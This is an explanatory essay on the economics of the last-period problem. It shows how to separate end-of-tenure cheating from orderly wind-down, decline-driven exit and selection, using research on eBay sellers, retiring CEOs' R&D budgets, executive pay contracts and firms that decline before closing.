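# Telling last-period cheating from orderly wind-down and selective exit

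## Why a bad final year has several explanations

In what economists call the last-period problem, agents lose restraint when they have no future dealings left to protect. An agent here is any person or body, such as a manager, seller, politician or firm, that acts with some freedom and whose conduct matters to others. Agents often behave well because they expect further dealings. A greengrocer who sells bad fruit loses customers the next week, and a mayor who neglects the roads may lose the next election. That reason to behave well disappears when the greengrocer is closing for good or the mayor is not running again.

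Some records of exits fit this expectation. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback just before they quit than their lifetime average. Such a pattern may reflect cheating by people who no longer fear punishment. It could also arise because agents cut back on effort that no longer has time to pay off, because they are leaving after things had already gone wrong, or because those who leave were weaker all along.

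The explanation matters because the remedies differ. A buyer can guard against cheating by holding back part of the payment until the goods have held up in use. This doesn't help a supplier whose machines have broken down. An owner who sensibly stops training apprentices in the final year needs no remedy.

### A supplier in its last year

Suppose a small firm makes metal brackets for a furniture maker. For ten years almost all the brackets hold. In the eleventh year many of them crack, and in December the firm closes. The furniture maker suspects that the owner had planned the closure since January and switched to cheaper steel because there were no repeat orders left to lose.

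Economic theory supports the suspicion of last-period cheating. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modelled a market in which buyers cannot check quality before they pay and no court enforces a seller's promises. If a seller cheats by delivering a bad batch, every buyer hears of it and stops buying from that seller. Sellers therefore stay honest only while their future sales are worth more to them than the one-time gain from cheating. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gives a more general form of this rule that covers any agreement without an outside enforcer.

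Klein and Leffler supposed that a firm has a final period and that both the firm and its buyers know when it comes. However high a price buyers pay in that period, the firm does best by delivering the lowest quality that will pass, since it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. A good reputation therefore earns nothing in the final period, so the firm has no reason to protect it in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the firm never produces high quality.

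Game theorists make the same argument about a chain store that faces a new rival in each of twenty towns, one after another. A price war costs the chain money and is worth fighting only if it scares off later rivals. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals, so the chain shares the market, whatever it did before. Rasmusen explains in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* that a reputation for fighting gains the chain nothing in the nineteenth town, because everyone already knows that it will share the market in the twentieth.

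Teachers of the subject apply the argument beyond shops. The overview of a Yale lecture, Open Yale Courses' *Repeated games*, describes a class that played the prisoner's dilemma two and three times in a row. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. Cooperation broke down, and the lecturer related the result to lame-duck leaders and people close to retirement. The classroom game illustrates the argument but does not test it.

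Whether buyers are cheated in a firm's last period depends largely on who knows the date. Klein and Leffler allow that a high enough price may still keep quality up if buyers know only that firms do not last forever, and not when a particular firm will close. Some buyers will then deal with a firm in its last period without knowing it, and those buyers get cheated. The furniture maker's suspicion requires that the owner knew about December and the customer did not. If both had known, the customer would have expected a worse bracket and offered less money for it, and there would have been no deception.

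The story is coherent, but there is no evidence that it happened. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and they deliberately leave out the courts to isolate the effect of repeat business. A real owner may have scruples, or a warranty to honour. The brackets may also have cracked for another reason. Perhaps the foreman who ran the furnace fell ill in the spring and the owner could not replace him. Brackets then cracked, customers left, and by December the firm could not pay its rent. The cracks would then have caused the closure, but the furniture maker's file would still show ten good years, a bad one, and a closing date.

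### Names for the possibilities

A *horizon effect* is any change in behaviour, blameworthy or not, caused by knowing that an end is near. An owner shows a horizon effect if the firm's coming closure leads them to buy cheaper steel, stop looking for new customers, or take unusual care over the last order out of pride.

*Opportunism* is a horizon effect in which the agent gains by breaking an obligation to others or by shifting onto them a burden they did not agree to bear. Economists of contracts use the word more broadly. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) described "post-contractual opportunistic behavior" as one cost of using markets, without referring specifically to endings. Here the word covers only conduct caused by the approaching end. *Wind-down* means stopping activities whose benefits would arrive too late to make them worthwhile, while still meeting obligations to others.

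The same act, with the same effect on a machine, can be either wind-down or opportunism. Suppose the bracket maker stops servicing a press. If she owns the press and will scrap it in December, servicing it would waste money, so skipping the service is wind-down. If she leases the press and has promised to return it in good order, skipping the service saves her money at the lessor's expense, which is opportunism.

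Other explanations involve no response to the end. In a *decline-driven exit*, falling performance causes the exit rather than being a reaction to it, as in the firm with the sick foreman. *Selection* is a difference between leavers and stayers that existed before any end was in sight, or that arises from who remains in the data. If a buyer deletes failing suppliers from its list of active ones, the average performance of the rest rises even though none has improved, and any group compared with them looks worse.

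An *exogenous end date* is one fixed by something unrelated to the agent's performance or choice, such as a legal term limit. The *principal* is the person or body for whom the agent acts, such as a company's shareholders or the voters who elected a governor. An agent can also owe obligations to others, as a company's manager does to its customers. These terms also apply to an *AI-run organization*, a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions. There the principal is the systems' operator, and the end may be a planned shutdown.

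### Splitting the gap in two

An observer who compares leavers with stayers sees a difference between two averages. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out a standard statistical method for decomposing such a difference, whatever the treatment. Here the "treatment" is knowing that the end is near.

Let Y(1) stand for the performance an agent would show in a given year with a known end ahead, and Y(0) for the performance the same agent would show in the same year with no end in sight. Both numbers belong to every agent, but an observer only ever sees one of them. Leavers show their Y(1) and stayers show their Y(0). Writing E[ · | exit] for an average over leavers and E[ · | stay] for an average over stayers, the observed gap is E[Y(1)|exit] − E[Y(0)|stay]. Now subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y(0)|exit], which is how the leavers would have done on average had no end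 been in sight:

E[Y(1)|exit] − E[Y(0)|stay] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)|exit] + (E[Y(0)|exit] − E[Y(0)|stay])

The first term on the right is the average horizon effect, which is the effect of the known end on those who left. It consists of opportunism and wind-down, minus any improvement the known end prompted. The term in brackets is the gap that would have existed without the known end, which Ding calls selection bias. It comes from recent shocks that pushed some agents out (decline-driven exit) and from lasting differences between the kinds of agent who leave and stay (selection in the narrower sense used here).

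The equation holds by arithmetic for any set of leavers and stayers, provided that they are labelled correctly. An owner who decides in November to close in December spent most of the year not expecting to close, so her annual figures are mostly Y(0). A firm that expected to close and then found a rescuer is counted as a stayer, though its managers worked for months as if the end were near. Researchers who study exits have to specify when the agents learned of the end, and often the date is a guess.

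A harder problem is that nobody can observe how the leavers would have done in that same year without the end. The observer can compute the average outcomes of leavers and stayers, but this third average, E[Y(0)|exit], has to come from an assumption or a clever comparison.

### Four histories with the same averages

The furniture maker in the earlier example now buys from forty suppliers, ten of which close in December. It rates every supplier each year. A typical supplier earns 80 points for delivering goods as agreed and 20 points for development work on next year's products, which no contract requires. Outstanding suppliers can score above 100. This year the thirty suppliers staying open average 100, and the ten that are closing average 90. At least four different histories would produce these figures.

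In the cheating history, the ten owners learn in January that they will close. If they had expected to stay open, they would have averaged 100. They buy cheaper steel, keep the closure secret and charge the old price. Their score for goods falls to 70, and their score for development stays at 20.

In the wind-down history, the owners also learn in January and would also have averaged 100. Every bracket they deliver is as good as before, so goods stay at 80. They halve their development work because the new products would reach the market after the business closed, so development falls to 10.

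In decline-driven exit, all forty suppliers are alike until the previous winter, when the ten lose key staff and cannot replace them. Brackets crack, and the score for goods drops to 70, as it would have even if the owners had meant to carry on for decades. Orders shrink through the summer, and the owners give up.

In the selection history, the suppliers' scores don't change this year. The ten have scored 90 for as long as the furniture maker has kept records, and the thirty have scored 100. Weaker suppliers earn less, so their owners are more willing to close when they find a better use of their time.

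| History | Leavers' average with no end in sight | Leavers' observed average | Effect of the known end | Gap that existed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 100 | 90 | −10 | 0 |
| Wind-down | 100 | 90 | −10 | 0 |
| Decline-driven exit | 90 | 90 | 0 | −10 |
| Selection | 90 | 90 | 0 | −10 |

How much of the gap the known end explains depends on c, the average in the column that nobody can observe. The effect of the known end is 90 − c and the gap that existed anyway is c − 100, so the two add up to −10 whatever c is. If c is 95, the end accounts for half of the gap. If c is 105, the leavers were the better suppliers, and the end lowered their average by 15 points, more than the raw comparison suggests. If c is 80, the end made them work harder. Ding notes that the bias can be arbitrarily large for outcomes without natural limits.

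So leavers may have cheated even when there is no gap between them and the stayers. Suppose the ten leavers are master craftsmen close to retirement who would have averaged 110, but cheating lowers their average to 100, the same as the stayers'. Most real groups of leavers will be mixtures, with perhaps 4 of the 10 missing points due to opportunism, 3 to wind-down, 2 to bad luck and 1 to long-standing differences.

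More detailed records can separate some of these explanations, but not all. Separate scores for goods and development would reveal the wind-down history, but cheating, decline and long-standing weakness would all still show up as 70 and 20. Ratings from earlier years would reveal the selection history, because those suppliers' ratings never fell. Cabral and Hortacsu's eBay study accounts for this by comparing sellers' last weeks with the same sellers' lifetime averages, so a seller who had always been careless would show no rise in complaints. But the comparison cannot distinguish a seller who stopped caring because she was about to quit from one who quit because a bad month had ruined her standing. They also found that sellers with lower reputations are more likely to exit, as one would expect if trouble drives people out.

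Ding repeats the statistician Harold Dorn's advice that planners of observational studies ask how they would proceed if they could run a controlled experiment. Here the experimenter would pick some of the forty suppliers at random in January and order them to close in December. Those suppliers and the rest would be alike on average, including in how they would have performed with no end in sight, so the term in brackets would average zero and the whole expected gap would be an effect of the end. No one will run that experiment on suppliers. The closest real substitute is an exogenous end date, such as a term limit, which forces out good and bad governors alike. It is not quite a lottery, since a governor in a final term has usually won more elections than one in a first term.

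Even the lottery could not distinguish cheating from orderly wind-down. It would show that the end lowered the average rating by 10 points whether owners had slipped bad steel to their customers or had stopped designing products they would never sell. The explanations therefore differ on whether the approaching end changed behaviour and, if it did, on who bore the loss.

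## The case that agents cheat when the future runs out

The case for opportunism starts from the idea that people lose less by breaking a promise as the end comes nearer, but gain just as much.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the bracket maker could save $20,000 by using cheaper steel for one quarter's deliveries. The furniture maker has an even chance of tracing the cracks to the steel, and if he does, he never orders again. Each further quarter of his business earns her $10,000. She counts income that arrives a quarter later at 95% of its face value, income two quarters away at 95% of that, and so on. Economists call the 0.95 a discount factor. She does best by staying honest as long as the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of detection times the discounted value of future dealings:

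G < p × v × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here G is the gain (20, in thousands), p the chance of detection (0.5), v the value of one quarter's dealings (10), δ the discount factor (0.95) and n the number of quarters left after this one.

| Quarters left | Discounted value of future dealings | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 17.6 |
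| 5 | 43.0 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 38.1 |

With five quarters left, cheating would gain the agent 20 but carry an expected loss of 21.5, so she does better by staying honest. With four left, the expected loss falls to 17.6 and she does better by cheating, even though her scruples and her customer are the same.

The calculation assumes that the furniture maker doesn't change his behaviour. If he knew the closing date, he could do the same sum and cut his price or his orders in advance, and the unravelling that Klein and Leffler described would begin. The calculation also counts only honest earnings. An owner who already means to cheat in the last quarter would lose that gain too if she were caught earlier. With the same figures, she stays honest until the second-to-last quarter, so this kind of cheating would cluster close to the exit.

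The chance of detection matters as much as the time left. If the furniture maker were certain to trace the fault, cheating would pay only with two or fewer quarters left. If he had a one in four chance of tracing it, cheating would pay with as many as ten left. A fault that appears only after the firm has closed loses the owner no future business, though a warranty that a court will enforce can still make the owner pay something for it.

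Research on eBay supports both parts of the expected loss. Cabral and Hortacsu's 2006 draft found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from about 7% before the first negative rating to about −7% after it (5% and −8% in the published 2010 version). Poor service might have caused both the rating and the fall in sales, so they also looked at 41 sellers whose first negative rating was evidently a mistake, because the buyer's comment was full of praise. Sales growth fell for these sellers too, from about 14% to −12%, so a negative rating hurts a seller's sales even when the service was good.

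The evidence on detection comes from a period when buyers' reports about eBay sellers became more accurate. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) reasoned that if the market improved because bad sellers were leaving, more sellers should have left. They did not find that increase, and concluded that the improvement came mainly from less moral hazard, which is the tendency to slack when others cannot easily see what you do, so the same sellers apparently behaved better when others could see more.

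Both studies support the general logic of the rule, but neither concerns people who know they are about to leave. The best-known evidence on such people is about the heads of large companies.

### Research budgets in a chief executive's last years

A research project that pays off in eight years may be worth a great deal to shareholders and nothing to a chief executive who retires in two, particularly if her bonus depends on this year's profit. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, tested whether executives in that position trim spending to make short-term profits look better. They examined research and development (R&D) budgets at firms in industries with substantial ongoing R&D.

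Dechow and Sloan found that chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years in office, and that the cuts were smaller when the executives owned more of the company's stock. They found no evidence that the cuts were associated with poor company performance or with cuts in investment that accountants capitalize.

Accounting rules help explain that last finding. American firms generally have to *expense* research, which means deducting its whole cost from profit in the year they spend the money. They *capitalize* a machine, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the deduction over the years they use it. A firm that cancels a $10 million research project therefore reports $10 million more profit that year, before tax. If it cancels a $10 million machine with a ten-year life, it reports only about $1 million more. An executive who wants to raise reported profit before she leaves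 will therefore cut research rather than machines.

A firm that is short of cash has no such reason to cut research but still buy the machine, since both purchases use cash equally. Neither does a firm that has run out of good projects in general. Dechow and Sloan report that research fell but capitalized investment did not, which is therefore what one would expect if executives were managing reported earnings. This evidence is not conclusive, because research usually takes longer to pay off than a machine does, and an executive who avoided all slow projects for some other reason might produce the same contrast.

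The finding on share ownership also fits the cheating explanation. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and is worth $15 million to the company. Cancelling it raises this year's profit by $10 million and lowers the company's value by $5 million. An executive with a bonus of 2% of profit gains $200,000. If she also owns 4% of the shares and keeps them, she loses $200,000 on them, which cancels the gain. With any larger stake, she would be better off keeping the project. If ill health or fading judgement caused the cuts, they would not obviously depend on her shareholding. But executives with large stakes may differ in other ways. Some will be founders who care about the laboratory for its own sake.

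Managers also cut research to meet profit targets when they are not about to leave. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* reports that firms that just met such a target had lower R&D growth and fewer patents afterwards than firms that just missed it. Chief executives who just missed earned less and left their firms more often. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's 2005 survey, cited in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, found that 78% of executives would give up a profitable project if it would make them miss a short-term earnings target. These findings make the motive credible. They also mean that an observer who sees a departing executive cut research to raise reported profits still has to show that she would not have done it with ten years left in the job.

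Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* starts from the same expectation, because bonuses depend on accounting profit and many investments pay off after the executive has left. Yet it reports that spending on R&D and advertising tends to be largest in a chief executive's final years. Cazier (2011) reviewed the literature in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs* and found that the results depend on the research design. Evidence of cuts comes mostly from comparing executives of different ages or tenures, and in a broad sample of large American companies he identified two factors that can make such comparisons misleading. Murphy and Zimmerman attribute both the spending changes and the departures to poor performance.

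*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* offers an explanation other than cheating for R&D cuts by executives near retirement. It points out that companies publish their R&D spending, so a cut is hardly hidden, and that Cheng (2004) found pay committees adjusting executives' contracts near retirement to deter opportunistic cuts. But shareholders who see the total fall do not see which projects the executive turned down, or how good they were. Cheng's result can also be read as evidence for cheating, because committees would have little reason to guard against cuts they did not expect.

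Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013) found in *CEO Investment Cycles* that firms disinvest early in a chief executive's tenure and invest more later, which complicates the finding on capitalized investment. If the firms Dechow and Sloan studied followed the same cycle, their research spending fell when other investment would normally have been rising, which makes the cut in research look more deliberate. That rise could also hide some restraint, since an executive might invest less than she otherwise would have without showing a reduction.

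### Why shareholders don't contract it away

Shareholders choose how to pay their executives and know when most of them will retire, so they can take the temptation to cheat into account when they write contracts. In *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, Marinovic and Varas (2019) built a mathematical model of the contract that is best for the firm and found that it still leaves some manipulation in place, with more of it in the final years.

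The executive in their model chooses how hard to work and how much to manipulate the performance measure, and the shareholders can see neither choice. Effort and manipulation both raise measured performance now, but manipulation damages the company later. If she leaves before the damage shows, others bear it.

Even at a fixed bonus rate, manipulating profit can become worthwhile as an executive nears departure. Suppose she receives 1% of profit each year she is in office, and each dollar of profit she pulls forward into this year costs the firm 50 cents in each of the next three years. If she has three or more years left after this one, pulling a dollar forward earns her one cent now and loses her one and a half cents later. With two years left, she breaks even. With one year left, she gains half a cent, and in her last year she keeps the whole cent.

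Marinovic and Varas reach the same conclusion in their fuller model. If manipulation were impossible, the best contract would tie an executive's pay to performance equally strongly throughout her tenure. When she can manipulate, she does too much of it under that contract, especially near the end. The firm does better by weakening the reward for current results and deferring more of her pay, so that she still has money at stake when the damage from earlier manipulation comes to light.

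Deferred pay works well while the CEO is still in the job. A payment that depends on performance in her eighth year encourages her to work hard that year and discourages manipulation in the previous seven, although it also gives her a reason to manipulate in the eighth. Pay that depends on performance after she retires can't encourage her to work. It also exposes her to the risk of a company that someone else now runs, and because she dislikes risk, the firm has to pay her extra to bear it. The best contract in the model includes some pay after retirement, but generally not enough to stop all manipulation. Long-term incentives are largest early in her tenure and fade towards the end. In her last years, her pay becomes very sensitive to short-term results, and she manipulates more.

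So more cheating near an exit need not mean that the board was careless, but this result depends on how manipulation works. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) analyses a different model, in which an entrepreneur can waste resources to change the profit that investors observe. If each extra dollar of distortion costs her the same, the best contract rules manipulation out. If small distortions cost little and larger ones cost increasingly more, the best contract sometimes tolerates a little manipulation because the investors get more effort in return.

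Steep final-year bonuses give an outsider reason to look for manipulation, but they do not prove it. In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026), the best contract ties pay more and more closely to performance as its end approaches, even though the agent has no reputation to protect and no way to manipulate. The cause is limited liability, a floor below which the contract cannot push the agent's payoff. With less time left, that floor constrains the principal less, so the principal can use stronger incentives.

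In Marinovic and Varas's model, shareholders foresee the executive's manipulation and write the contract with it in mind, which makes it less clear that the manipulation wrongs them. She still hides it from them, but the case for calling manipulation opportunism is stronger when the people who lose had no chance to allow for it.

### Complaints against departing eBay sellers

Buyers on eBay are usually in that weaker position, since sellers do not announce when they will stop trading. Cabral and Hortacsu collected the records of 819 sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies (collectible soft toys) between October 2002 and March 2003. When they checked again in January 2004, 152 sellers had made no transaction for 45 days, and eBay no longer recognised the names of another 104. They counted both groups, nearly a third of the sample, as exits.

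The 2006 draft compares departed sellers' last 25 sales with their whole histories. It covers only sellers whose records were still readable and leaves out those who had stayed on as buyers. Negative comments made up 4.38% of the feedback on the last 25 sales, against 1.61% over whole histories, a difference that is statistically significant at the 1% level. That is about 1.1 negative comments per 25 sales, compared with 0.4 at the whole-history rate. The abstract of the published version gives no percentages.

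One seller had 22,755 positive ratings and had drawn only 54 complaints before her last 25 sales, which drew 11 more complaints. Her record suggests that she exploited her good reputation as she was leaving.

Cabral and Hortacsu also classified individual exits, calling one "opportunistic" if the share of negative comments in the seller's last 25 sales was more than twice the share over the seller's whole history. For a seller at the average lifetime rate of 1.61%, the threshold is 3.22%. One negative comment in 25 sales is 4%, which is enough to classify that seller's exit as opportunistic.

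A seller who has changed nothing can also get the label by chance. If every sale carries the same 1.61% risk of a complaint, the probability of at least one complaint in 25 sales is 1 − 0.9839^25, or about one in three, and one complaint is enough for the label.

The risk of a false label also depends on the seller's past complaint rate. At a lifetime rate of 0.5%, chance alone produces a false label about 12% of the time. At just below 2%, where a single complaint is still enough, it does so about 40% of the time. This affects a second result in the draft, that sellers with more complaints on record in May 2003 were more likely to make an opportunistic exit later. Worse records may predict profit-taking, but over much of the range they would also predict more false labels, so the number of opportunistic exits under this definition should not be used as a count of cheats.

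The rise in the average from 1.61% to 4.38% does not depend on the label, and chance complaints spread evenly over a seller's career would not produce it. But complaints may not be spread evenly if they influence when sellers quit. If sellers had a constant 1.61% risk throughout and quit straight after a complaint, their last 25 sales would contain that complaint plus, on average, 0.39 from the other 24, a rate of about 5.5%. That is higher than the rate Cabral and Hortacsu observed, even though these sellers behaved no worse at the end.

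Cabral and Hortacsu's own model of eBay explains the same pattern in another way. In the model, a weak seller works hard while her record is spotless and slackens after the first complaint, since she then has less reputation to protect. Her complaints therefore bunch towards the later part of her career whether or not she plans to leave. This reasoning is close to the rule for when cheating is worthwhile, because her future dealings have lost value, but the loss comes from her damaged record and can occur even if she expects to keep selling.

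The seller with 11 complaints in 25 sales is much harder to explain away. Quitting after one bad rating would account for one complaint, and luck at her earlier rate would account for almost none of the others, so something about her trading had changed. She may have taken buyers' money knowing that she would soon be gone, or her supplier may have stopped delivering. Either could produce the same number of complaints. Cabral and Hortacsu sorted sellers' first and second complaints by cause, such as misdescribed goods or parcels that never arrived. Sorting the complaints from the final 25 sales in the same way, and finding out when each seller decided to stop, would give better evidence about cheating than the totals do.

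## The case that decline comes first and causes the exit

An eBay seller who gets complaints because her supplier has failed may also leave the site because of that failure. In a decline-driven exit like hers, the final year can look bad even if nobody foresaw the end.

If decline comes first and causes the exit, poor results should make an exit more likely even when the agent did not cause them. The decline should also often begin before anyone could have known the closing date. Research on chief executives mainly addresses the first prediction, and research on firms mainly addresses the second.

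### How many executives leave because of poor results

Companies do not have to reveal why a chief executive left, so researchers usually infer whether a departure was forced or voluntary from the executive's age, press reports and the way the company announced the change. Jenter and Lewellen (2017), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, instead asked how many departures, whether forced or voluntary, would not have happened if performance had been good.

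Jenter and Lewellen assume that departures at the best-performing companies have nothing to do with performance and would happen at the same rate at any company. If 5% of chief executives left each year at the best companies and 30% left at the worst, poor performance would account for the extra 25 percentage points. They estimate that 38% to 55% of all departures are performance-induced in this sense, about twice the share that earlier studies classed as forced.

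Many of these departures look voluntary. Each year, 6.8% of chief executives leave "voluntarily" at companies in the top 5% for share returns, compared with 13.7% at companies in the bottom 5%. If the rate at the top is the right baseline, about half of the "voluntary" departures at the bottom would not have happened with better results. Chief executives aged 60 or over also leave more often when performance is low, although the usual classification counts almost none of them as forced out. So a retirement at 62 may be a reaction to a bad year rather than a long-standing plan.

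Departures of this kind can produce a bad final year without any change in behaviour. Suppose a thousand equally able executives run a thousand similar companies, and none of them cheats or slackens. In a given year, 800 of the companies earn a 10% return and 200 unlucky ones earn 2%. After a good year 5% of executives leave, and after a bad year 30% do, so 40 leave the lucky companies and 60 leave the unlucky ones. In that final year, the leavers' companies earned 5.2% on average and the stayers' companies earned 8.8%.

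A defender of the cheating explanation could object that Jenter and Lewellen assume poor performance causes the departure. They measure performance by share returns in the years before the departure. If investors noticed that an executive who planned to leave was neglecting the company's future, they would sell its shares, and Jenter and Lewellen would then mistake an effect of the planned departure for its cause.

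This objection is weaker when the bad results come from outside the company. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) asked whether boards dismiss executives for events beyond their control. Using 1,590 departures between 1993 and 2001, they split each company's performance into a part shared with its industry and a part specific to the company. When the industry part fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the probability of a forced departure rose by about 50%. One executive's loss of effort can hardly lower the performance of a whole industry, so in these cases the decline helped to cause the exit.

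Denis and Denis (1995), as described in Du and Lin's *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions* (2011), studied 908 changes of top management that the *Wall Street Journal* announced between 1985 and 1988. Operating performance fell sharply before forced departures but not before normal retirements. Normal retirees usually have the longest notice of their departure, so if notice alone damaged current results, performance should have fallen before their retirements too.

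Retiring executives may have cut research even if profits didn't fall before they left, because cutting research raises current profit. An executive who manipulates earnings would also leave after a year that looked good. Falling profits before an exit are therefore better evidence of real trouble than of cheating that raises current profit.

### Research budgets when performance is poor

A company with falling sales has less money for research and perhaps fewer projects worth funding. Its board may replace the chief executive at about the same time. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, tried to separate the effect of poor performance from the effect of the departure. According to Du and Lin, Murphy and Zimmerman took departures from *Forbes* magazine's annual pay surveys for 1971 to 1989. The study covered research, advertising, capital spending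 and accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands.

Murphy and Zimmerman compared the year of the departure with the five years before it. Because poor results might have caused both the departure and the spending cuts, they used a system of equations that let the departure depend on other conditions at the company, and they controlled for performance. They then found no statistically significant link between the departure and research, advertising or capital spending. They attributed the declines in research and advertising before departures to poor performance.

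The timing of the cuts also counts against blaming the outgoing executives. On average, they did not reduce research in their last full year or in the year they left, but their successors did during their first four years in the job.

Murphy and Zimmerman also separated good performers from poor ones. They compared market-adjusted research and advertising spending from the year before the departure to five years after it with earlier levels. Spending did not differ significantly at the good performers but was significantly lower at the poor ones. A chief executive who retires on schedule from a healthy company has time to cut research to raise a last bonus, yet these companies show no significant cut.

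Murphy and Zimmerman found more room for managers' discretion in the accounts. At poorly performing companies whose executives did not leave through a routine retirement, accruals lowered reported profit in the year of the change. This fits a "big bath", in which a new chief executive books as many costs as possible, blames the predecessor and is then judged against a low starting point. But accruals stayed negative the next year, when a big bath should have produced a rebound. Outgoing executives who wanted to hide bad results would have raised reported profit.

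Dechow and Sloan, by contrast, found no evidence that poor performance accompanied the research cuts in executives' final years. Their choice of companies could explain part of the disagreement, since they studied only industries with heavy research spending. A company that has $1 billion in sales and spends 10% of that on research can raise its pre-tax profit by $10 million if it cuts research by a tenth. With the same sales, a company that spends 0.5% gains only $500,000 from the same proportional cut. An executive at the first company has much more to gain from cheating on research, and a study that averages over both kinds of company could miss the cheating.

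The two studies may also differ because performance is hard to measure. Suppose a drug company learns in March that its main product will fail. The board starts looking for a new chief executive and the laboratory loses its budget, but reported profit stays high until the following year. A researcher who looked at profit would see a research cut without poor performance, even though the bad news caused both the cut and the chief executive's departure.

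Controlling for performance can also hide part of the effect being studied. If an executive cancels valuable projects and the share price drops as a result, a researcher who adjusts for the share price will miss some of the harm the executive did. Even when a result is insignificant, there may be an effect that is too small or too uneven for the sample to detect.

Later work tends to support Murphy and Zimmerman. Cazier followed the same chief executives over time, instead of comparing older with younger ones, and found no cut in research as they approached retirement. Comparisons by age can mislead because a mature manufacturer may have both an older chief executive and a smaller laboratory than a young software company, even if the older executive never cut research.

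*Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (Gibbons and Murphy 1992) reported that research and advertising spending tends to be largest in a chief executive's final years. This fits poorly with the explanation that decline causes the exit, as well as with cheating, since either would be expected to reduce spending. The pattern may arise because executives of thriving companies keep their jobs longer, so their last years tend to follow a long run of growth. Even so, spending can be at its highest and still be lower than it otherwise would have been.

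### Firms that weaken years before they close

Firms that close often decline for much longer beforehand than departing executives do. Griliches and Regev (1995) found that Israeli firms that closed were already less productive several years earlier, which they called the "shadow of death". They measured total factor productivity, which is a firm's output relative to all its inputs combined, such as labour and machinery.

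*The Shadow of Death* (Kiyota and Takizawa, 2006) uses a simple model from the economist Hugo Hopenhayn to explain how firms can decline before they close even when nobody knows the closing date. Each firm's productivity changes by chance from year to year, but a firm that does badly this year is more likely to do badly next year. The firm closes when its profits fall below some minimum. Because productivity usually changes gradually, most firms have several weak years before reaching that minimum. An observer looking back from the closing date sees a steady decline, although the owner may have hoped for a recovery every year.

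Kiyota and Takizawa tested whether decline precedes exit among Japanese manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers from 1995 to 2002, with more than 2,100 firms in each year. They estimated how a surviving firm's chance of exiting in the next year depended on its current and earlier productivity. Firms that exited were already performing worse than survivors five years earlier. The result held after they controlled for the number of workers and for lasting, unrecorded differences between firms.

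Their definition of exit weakens the result somewhat. They counted a firm as having exited when it disappeared from a government survey that covers only firms with at least 50 workers, so a struggling firm that shrank from 55 workers to 45 would count as an exit even if it was still trading.

In *The shadow of death*, Carreira and Teixeira (2009) had better records of closure, because they counted a Portuguese firm as closed only if the tax authority had listed it as dead. They used annual data on about 1,900 manufacturers from 1991 to 2000, kept only firms at least ten years old, and observed 293 closings. The productivity of closing firms fell over several years before the end. This fits decline-driven exit better than low productivity alone would, since a firm that had always been weak would have low productivity without any decline.

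The largest of these studies, Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner's *Lingering illness or sudden death?* (2012), concerns jobs. It uses social security records covering half of all individual workplaces in Germany to compare those that closed between 1980 and 2003 in West Germany, and between 1998 and 2003 in East Germany, with others that survived for at least five more years. It focuses mainly on workplaces that had at least ten employees five years before the closure.

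On average, the closing workplaces shrank in each of their last five years, and faster as closure approached. In the final year their employment fell by about 40%, almost 40 percentage points worse than at the survivors. The difference remained when Fackler and colleagues matched closing workplaces with similar survivors. They counted a workplace as a survivor only if it had five more years ahead of it, which kept workplaces already close to failure out of the comparison. But this also made the comparison group healthier than the typical open workplace, which widens the gap.

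Individual workplaces varied a good deal around these averages. In West Germany, 17% of closing workplaces added no staff in any of the five years, compared with 6% of survivors. So most closing workplaces had grown in at least one of those years, and their managers would have had some reason to think that the trouble was passing.

Fackler and colleagues reasoned that managers trying to save a firm would lay off the least productive workers first, which would raise the average skill of those who remain. If workers were leaving because they expected the firm to fail, the most skilled would find other jobs first and average skill would fall. In the German data, the remaining workforce became more skilled relative to that of surviving firms, which suggests that managers were cutting back in the hope of staying open. Studies from Austria and the American state of Maryland suggest the opposite,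 that skilled workers leave early.

Some owners could have known their exit date five years ahead, such as a founder who plans to retire at 65, but a bankruptcy is much harder to foresee. Fackler and colleagues cite Hambrick and D'Aveni (1988), who compared 57 large bankruptcies with 57 matched survivors and found that the failing firms were already performing worse at a very early stage. Few managers at that stage would have been acting as if they knew the firm was in its final year.

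Not every closing firm declines first. Wagner (1999) studied manufacturers in the German state of Lower Saxony and found falling employment in only a small fraction of those that closed. Carreira and Teixeira found that some highly productive firms closed and many unproductive ones stayed open. They also cite Baily and colleagues (1992), who ranked American factories by productivity in 1972 and followed them to 1977. About 50% of those that closed came from the least productive two-fifths and roughly 30% from the most productive two-fifths. If productivity didn't affect closure, both figures would be 40%, so low productivity makes closure more likely but leaves many closures unexplained. An owner may close a good factory because she has a better use for her time.

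### The dip before training programmes

Labour economists met the same problem when they tried to measure whether job training raises earnings. *Labour by Design* (2022) recounts that Ashenfelter (1978) found trainees' earnings tend to fall before they join a programme, both in absolute terms and compared with people who do not train. Economists now call this Ashenfelter's dip. People often enrol because they have just had a bad year, and *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) gives job loss as the prime example of what causes the dip.

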